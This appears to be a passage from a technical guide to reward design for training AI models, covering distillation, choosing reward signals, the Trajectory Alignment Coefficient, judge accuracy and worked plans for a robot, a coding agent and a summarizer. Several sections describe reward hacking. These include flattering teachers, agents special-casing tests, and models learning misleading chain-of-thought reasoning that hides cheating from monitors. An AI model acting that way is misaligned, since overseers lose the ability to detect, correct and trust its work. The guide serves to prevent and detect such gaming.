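| Method | Steps | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 0 | 71.5 | 40.6 |
| RLHF | 100 | 81.7 | 68.6 |
| RLHF | 160 | 80.7 | 71.2 |
| Distillation | 52 | 85.5 | 71.0 |

Distillation reached about the same score on creative writing in a third of the steps, and a higher score on hard prompts. But the comparison leaves out the RLHF run that produced the teacher checkpoint. Distillation still depends on that run, and transfers its result to a model that has learned other things in the meantime.

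The student also copies the teacher's faults. If the RLHF teacher flatters users, flattering words get a positive advantage, and no separate reward penalizes them. A developer should therefore test each teacher for reward hacking before using it, even if it has the best benchmark scores.

Distillation could remove much of the need to choose an order. Developers can train a separate specialist for each area from the same SFT model, then distill them into one student model. Chang and colleagues mention this approach, citing DeepSeek-V4 (2026), but did not try it. No specialist trains on top of another, so RLHF can't damage the instruction specialist and RLVR can't damage the preference specialist. But developers still have to decide which specialist teaches the student on each prompt. If a prompt asks for a summary of at most 300 words, the instruction specialist would keep to the limit, but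 the preference specialist would probably write a better summary, and the student can match only one of them.

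## Choosing a method and checking the reward

The answers to six questions about a task usually determine which signal to use for each part of it. A designer should ask them in order, because a reliable checking program removes much of the need for judges, and a model can't learn from a reward it never earns.

### Six questions

The designer should first ask whether a program can check success. She can find out quickly by writing the check and running it on twenty outputs she likes and twenty she doesn't. If it separates them, it should be the main reward. If it works for only part of the task, she can use it for that part and a judge for the rest. Where no program works but a written standard exists, as with OpenAI's rules on refusals, a rubric is more direct than comparisons. Comparisons suit qualities that people recognise but can't write down.

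Next, she needs to know whether the learner ever succeeds unaided. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a GRPO group of G attempts mixes successes and failures, and so teaches the model something, with probability

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, a group of eight attempts has an 8% chance of including both successes and failures when p is 1%, an 83% chance when p is 20% and a 34% chance when p is 95%. When p is near zero, the designer has good reason to use example answers, easier tasks or partial credit, or, for a robot, a shaping potential. If p is near one, the designer needs harder tasks.

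A developer can test whether judges recognise better behaviour by giving them pairs whose right answer she knows, with the same material and time as in the real labelling. If they do little better than chance, training on their choices would reward whatever persuades them. In that case, she can show them more, ask narrower questions, or have a program measure what they can't see.

The fourth question is how hard training will optimise the reward. Picking the best of four answers optimises it only slightly, so a rough reward is good enough. Over thousands of updates with a weak KL penalty, the model will learn to exploit many of the reward's flaws. For a long run, it is therefore better to use a check that is hard to fool or, if there isn't one, a bounded score and new preference comparisons.

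The cost of a label varies widely. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) measured the cost of using language models to grade answers to medical questions against a rubric. Grading 1,000 answers cost $133 with Claude Opus 4.6, which judged one criterion at a time, and 45 cents with Gemma 4 26B, an open model that judged up to three at once. Each of their training runs graded about 96,000 answers, which at those rates would cost about $12,800 with Opus or $43 with Gemma. Cheap labels make online training practical. If only people can judge, a few hundred comparisons are probably more useful for correcting a formula or testing an AI judge than for training a reward model from scratch.

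Finally, the designer should consider how much harm a wrong pass would do. Rejecting a good answer wastes some training, but passing a bad one teaches the model a mistake that may reach users. Suppose a model solves a problem 1% of the time and a check passes 2% of wrong answers, so that only a third of passing answers are correct. Adding a second check with the same error rate would raise that share to 96% if the two checks err independently, though two sets of tests by the same programmer probably don't. Where wrong passes would do serious harm, the designer should use a gate and accept a checker that is too strict.

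### Testing a designed reward on comparisons

A designer can test a reward before she trains anything on it. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proposed a score for this, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. An expert compares pairs of recorded attempts, the designer calculates each attempt's return under her reward, and the coefficient measures how well the two agree:

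$$\sigma_{\mathrm{TAC}} = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

P is the number of pairs that the reward and the expert rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X₀ counts the pairs that only the reward ties, and Y₀ those that only the expert ties. The coefficient runs from −1 to 1. Without ties, a score of 0.6 means that the reward ranks 80% of the pairs in the same order as the expert.

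Suppose a walking robot's return is the distance it covers in metres, minus w for each stumble. An expert compares five pairs of clips:

| Pair | First clip | Second clip | Expert prefers | Returns with w = 1 | w = 3 | w = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 m, 1 stumble | 5 m, 1 stumble | First | 8 and 4 | 6 and 2 | 4 and 0 |
| 2 | 4 m, none | 8 m, 1 stumble | Second | 4 and 7 | 4 and 5 | 4 and 3 |
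| 3 | 6 m, none | 6 m, 2 stumbles | First | 6 and 4 | 6 and 0 | 6 and −4 |
| 4 | 7 m, none | 10 m, 2 stumbles | First | 7 and 8 | 7 and 4 | 7 and 0 |
| 5 | 5 m, none | 6 m, 1 stumble | First | 5 and 5 | 5 and 3 | 5 and 1 |
| Coefficient | | | | 0.45 | 1 | 0.6 |

With w at 1, the reward ranks three pairs as the expert does, reverses the fourth and ties the fifth, so the coefficient is 2/√(5 × 4), or 0.45. With w at 5, the penalty for a stumble is so large that the reward ranks the second pair wrongly. Any w between 1.5 and 4 gives a coefficient of 1, so five pairs leave the right weight quite uncertain.

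Muslimani and colleagues proved that potential-based shaping doesn't change the coefficient when the attempts share the same distribution of starting states. The coefficient therefore tests the goal, not how quickly a learner will reach it. An expert can also compare gambles, such as a car that crashes on one trip in ten against one that stays parked, to test whether the crash penalty is large enough. But the coefficient covers only the behaviour in the clips. If no clip shows a robot shuffling along on its knees, a reward that favours shuffling can still score 1. The designer should include clips from policies trained on several rewards, and of any exploits she already knows about.

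#### A test with 11 practitioners

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether the coefficient helps people write better rewards. They asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to tune the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task. Everyone saw 15 pairs of clips with an expert's preferences, and the return of each clip under the current weights. Six of the 11 also saw the coefficient. The researchers then trained policies on each person's final weights.

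These policies landed on the target pad 63% of the time in the group with the coefficient and 20% in the group without it. Participants with the coefficient also reported about 30% less mental workload. They still adjusted the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 in the other group.

The difference in landings was statistically significant, but it depends on very few people. The group without the coefficient had five success rates with a mean of 0.20 and a standard error of 0.20, so one reward must have worked nearly always and the other four must have failed nearly always. One more successful reward would have doubled that group's mean. Both groups had the returns needed to work out the agreement, so the benefit seems to come from having a single number to improve.

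#### Learning the weights instead

Because tuning was still so laborious, Muslimani and colleagues went on to learn the reward from the comparisons. The coefficient itself is no use for gradient-based training, since it jumps when a pair changes order and stays flat otherwise. Their Soft-TAC replaces the count with a smooth curve:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y \tanh\big(\alpha\,(G(\tau_1) - G(\tau_2))\big)\big]$$

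G is the return, y is 1 if the expert prefers the first attempt and −1 if she prefers the second, and α sets the steepness. Soft-TAC differs from the usual Bradley–Terry loss mainly on pairs where the reward strongly disagrees with the expert's label. If the reward gives the rejected attempt a return that is higher by 5, the gradient with respect to the gap between the returns has size 0.99 under the usual loss and 0.0002 under Soft-TAC with α at 1. The smaller gradient helps when the label is wrong, but it does little to correct the reward when the reward is wrong.

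Soft-TAC learned weights from 148 comparisons, and policies trained with them landed on the pad 70% of the time. The rate was 50% with the usual loss, a difference within the noise, and 100% with the task's own reward. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, policies trained with either loss earned only about 40% of the return that the true reward produced. Soft-TAC had a clearer advantage in the racing game Gran Turismo 7, where its policies' fastest laps averaged 271 seconds, compared with 278 for the usual loss and 276 for the game's default reward.

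Once a designer has chosen her features, learning the weights seems to work about as well as tuning them by hand with the coefficient. She can then calculate the coefficient on comparisons she left out of the fit.

### How accurate a judge has to be

To test a checker or an AI judge, a designer can run it on answers that someone has marked carefully and count how often the two agree. Plesner and colleagues examined how well this figure predicts the quality of the trained policy. They used 12 language models as judges and trained Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters with GRPO, on medical, legal and financial questions with rubrics. Three stronger models provided the reference verdicts and also scored the finished policies. The table shows some of the results on hard medical questions:

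| Judge used in training | Agreement with the reference models | Score of the 8-billion policy | Score of the 1.7-billion policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 85% | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 81% | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 79% | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3 8B | 77% | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 65% | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| LFM2 24B | 52% | 0.21 | 0.03 |

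The judge with 52% agreement was close to guessing, and training with it ruined the smaller policy. Between 65% and 85%, higher agreement did not reliably produce a better policy. Training with Qwen3 8B as the judge failed despite 77% agreement, and the researchers don't know why. A designer can therefore use agreement to reject bad judges, but needs short training runs to choose among the rest.

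Across all three fields, policies trained with Gemma 4 26B as the judge scored on average 1 point out of 100 below those trained with the best judge in each comparison. Grading with Gemma cost about 1% as much as grading with the reference models. Plesner and colleagues chose this judge after seeing the results, and they didn't repeat runs in a controlled way. They also never trained a policy with one of the reference models, so a more expensive judge might have done better.

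Agreement is a loose guide partly because GRPO compares answers only with others to the same prompt. A judge that wrongly marks the same criterion as unmet in all eight answers makes eight errors without changing the advantages, but making that error only on the shortest answer trains the policy to write more. The researchers also measured agreement on answers from an untrained model, while the policy's answers changed throughout training.

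Reward-model benchmarks such as RewardBench have the same weakness. They measure how often a reward model scores the better of two fixed answers higher, but training pushes the policy toward answers that the reward model overrates. This may be why the more accurate of two story judges produced the worse policy.

The kind of error a checker makes can matter more than the number of errors. Plesner and colleagues cite their earlier experiment on programming tasks, in which randomly flipping up to 20% of the test results lowered the final score by only about 1 point. With 20% of verdicts flipped, a correct answer still earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one 0.2, so training favours the correct answer. But if a checker always passes one kind of wrong answer, the policy can earn full reward by giving that kind of answer.

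### Checks during training

The most important check during training is a measure that the reward doesn't use, such as withheld tests, a judge from another model family or an expert's verdict on a sample. The measure needs enough examples. The ranking in one of Verma's evaluations changed when he expanded it from 36 samples to 500. For a model that gets half its answers right, the standard error is 8 points with 36 samples and 2 points with 500.

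The designer should also read some of the highest-scoring answers at each checkpoint, because exploits are most likely to appear there. If one in ten answers uses an exploit, a random sample of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one.

Answer length is easy to record, and either a rise or a fall can be a sign of trouble. In the legal and financial runs by Plesner and colleagues, average length rose from around 2,000 tokens to about 4,900, just under the 5,000-token limit. By the end, the limit cut off between 35% and 96% of the answers, depending on the run. The researchers couldn't tell how much of the growth was useful detail. When they trained their smallest model on medical questions with their weakest judge, the model's answers shrank from 808 tokens to about one.

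A designer should write the stopping rule before training starts, because a rising reward makes it tempting to continue. She might stop and return to the best checkpoint if the held-out score is more than two standard errors below its best value at two evaluations in a row, or if several of the twenty answers use the same trick. An agent can do harm during training, so OpenAI's guidelines of 29 September 2026 include an automatic pause if nobody confirms a high-priority alert within a set time, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*.

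#### Keeping the reasoning out of the reward

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, monitoring this reasoning can reveal misbehaviour far more effectively than monitoring only actions and answers. For example, a coding agent may write that it plans to special-case the tests.

OpenAI's September guidelines advise developers to hide the chain of thought from automated graders, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports. An earlier OpenAI post, *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, explains why. If the reward depends on the reasoning, a model may learn to write misleading reasoning. It could then keep cheating without mentioning it, and developers would lose their best way of finding out.

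OpenAI wrote that post after graders had seen the chain of thought in some of its own training runs. In Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, an outside reviewer assessed the evidence that this had not made the models harder to monitor, and mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. OpenAI has kept its policy of avoiding such grading. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company also tests during training how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

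A designer can keep the model's reasoning out of the reward by giving the grader only the answer and the record of actions, while a separate monitor reads the reasoning. If the monitor finds cheating, she should stop the run and fix the task or the check. Subtracting reward for the cheating it found would make the reward depend on the reasoning again.

### Three plans

The table gives answers to the six questions for three tasks: teaching a four-legged robot to walk at a set speed with a natural gait, training an agent to fix software bugs, and writing the 300-word summary.

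| Question | Robot's gait | Coding agent | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a program check success? | Speed, falls and torque, but not naturalness | Mostly, with tests | Length only |
| Does the learner succeed unaided? | No, but partial speed already earns reward | On some tasks | Rarely, because drafts run too long |
| Can judges recognise better behaviour? | Yes for naturalness, no for torque | Yes for readability, only slowly for correctness | Yes, if they have the document |
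| How hard will training optimise the reward? | Very hard, over millions of simulated steps | Very hard, and the agent has tools | Moderately |
| What does a label cost? | Seconds of a person's time | Computing time to run the tests | Minutes of a reader's time, or a fraction of a cent for a cheap AI judge |
| What does a wrong pass cost? | Little in simulation, a damaged robot outside it | A hidden bug and a habit of cheating | A few extra words, or an invented fact |

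For the gait, the designer writes a reward with terms for speed, falls, smoothness and torque. An expert then compares 150 pairs of clips from policies trained with different weights. The designer sets the torque weight herself, because the expert can't see torque, and fits the other weights to 100 of the pairs. If the reward agrees with the expert on 40 of the remaining 50 pairs, its coefficient is 0.6, with a standard error of about 0.11, so a rise from 0.6 to 0.7 would mean little. If no set of weights scores well, her terms probably leave out something the expert sees, and she can add a learned correction. During training she plots torque separately and watches the robot from a second angle. The first trials on the real robot run slowly, with a hard limit on torque.

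The coding agent gets a reward of 1 if every training test passes and 0 otherwise. The designer keeps the test files where the agent can't change them and withholds a third of the tests from training. Before training, she samples eight attempts at each task and sets aside the tasks that the model always or never solves. If too few tasks remain, she begins with SFT on worked solutions. At each evaluation she reads twenty passing programs and compares the pass rates on the training and withheld tests. She stops if the gap widens by more than 5 percentage points. A monitor reads the agent's reasoning but doesn't affect its reward. She can leave comparisons of readability for a short preference-tuning stage afterwards, which should include agent tasks as well as chat.

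The summary needs a gate for length and a judge for quality. Because most first drafts are too long, the designer starts with SFT or partial credit. She switches to the gate once about a fifth of the summaries pass, when most groups of eight will contain both passes and failures. Readers compare 200 pairs of summaries with the document in front of them. The designer uses their choices to test several cheap AI judges, each with a rubric that lists the main points and penalises invented facts. She rejects the judges that do little better than chance, briefly trains a policy with each of two others, and asks readers which policy's summaries they prefer.

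She still has to watch length after adding the gate. If the judge favours longer summaries, the average may rise to 299 words without failing the check. To see whether the writing has improved, she can have readers compare old and new summaries of about the same length, and end the run when they no longer prefer the new ones.
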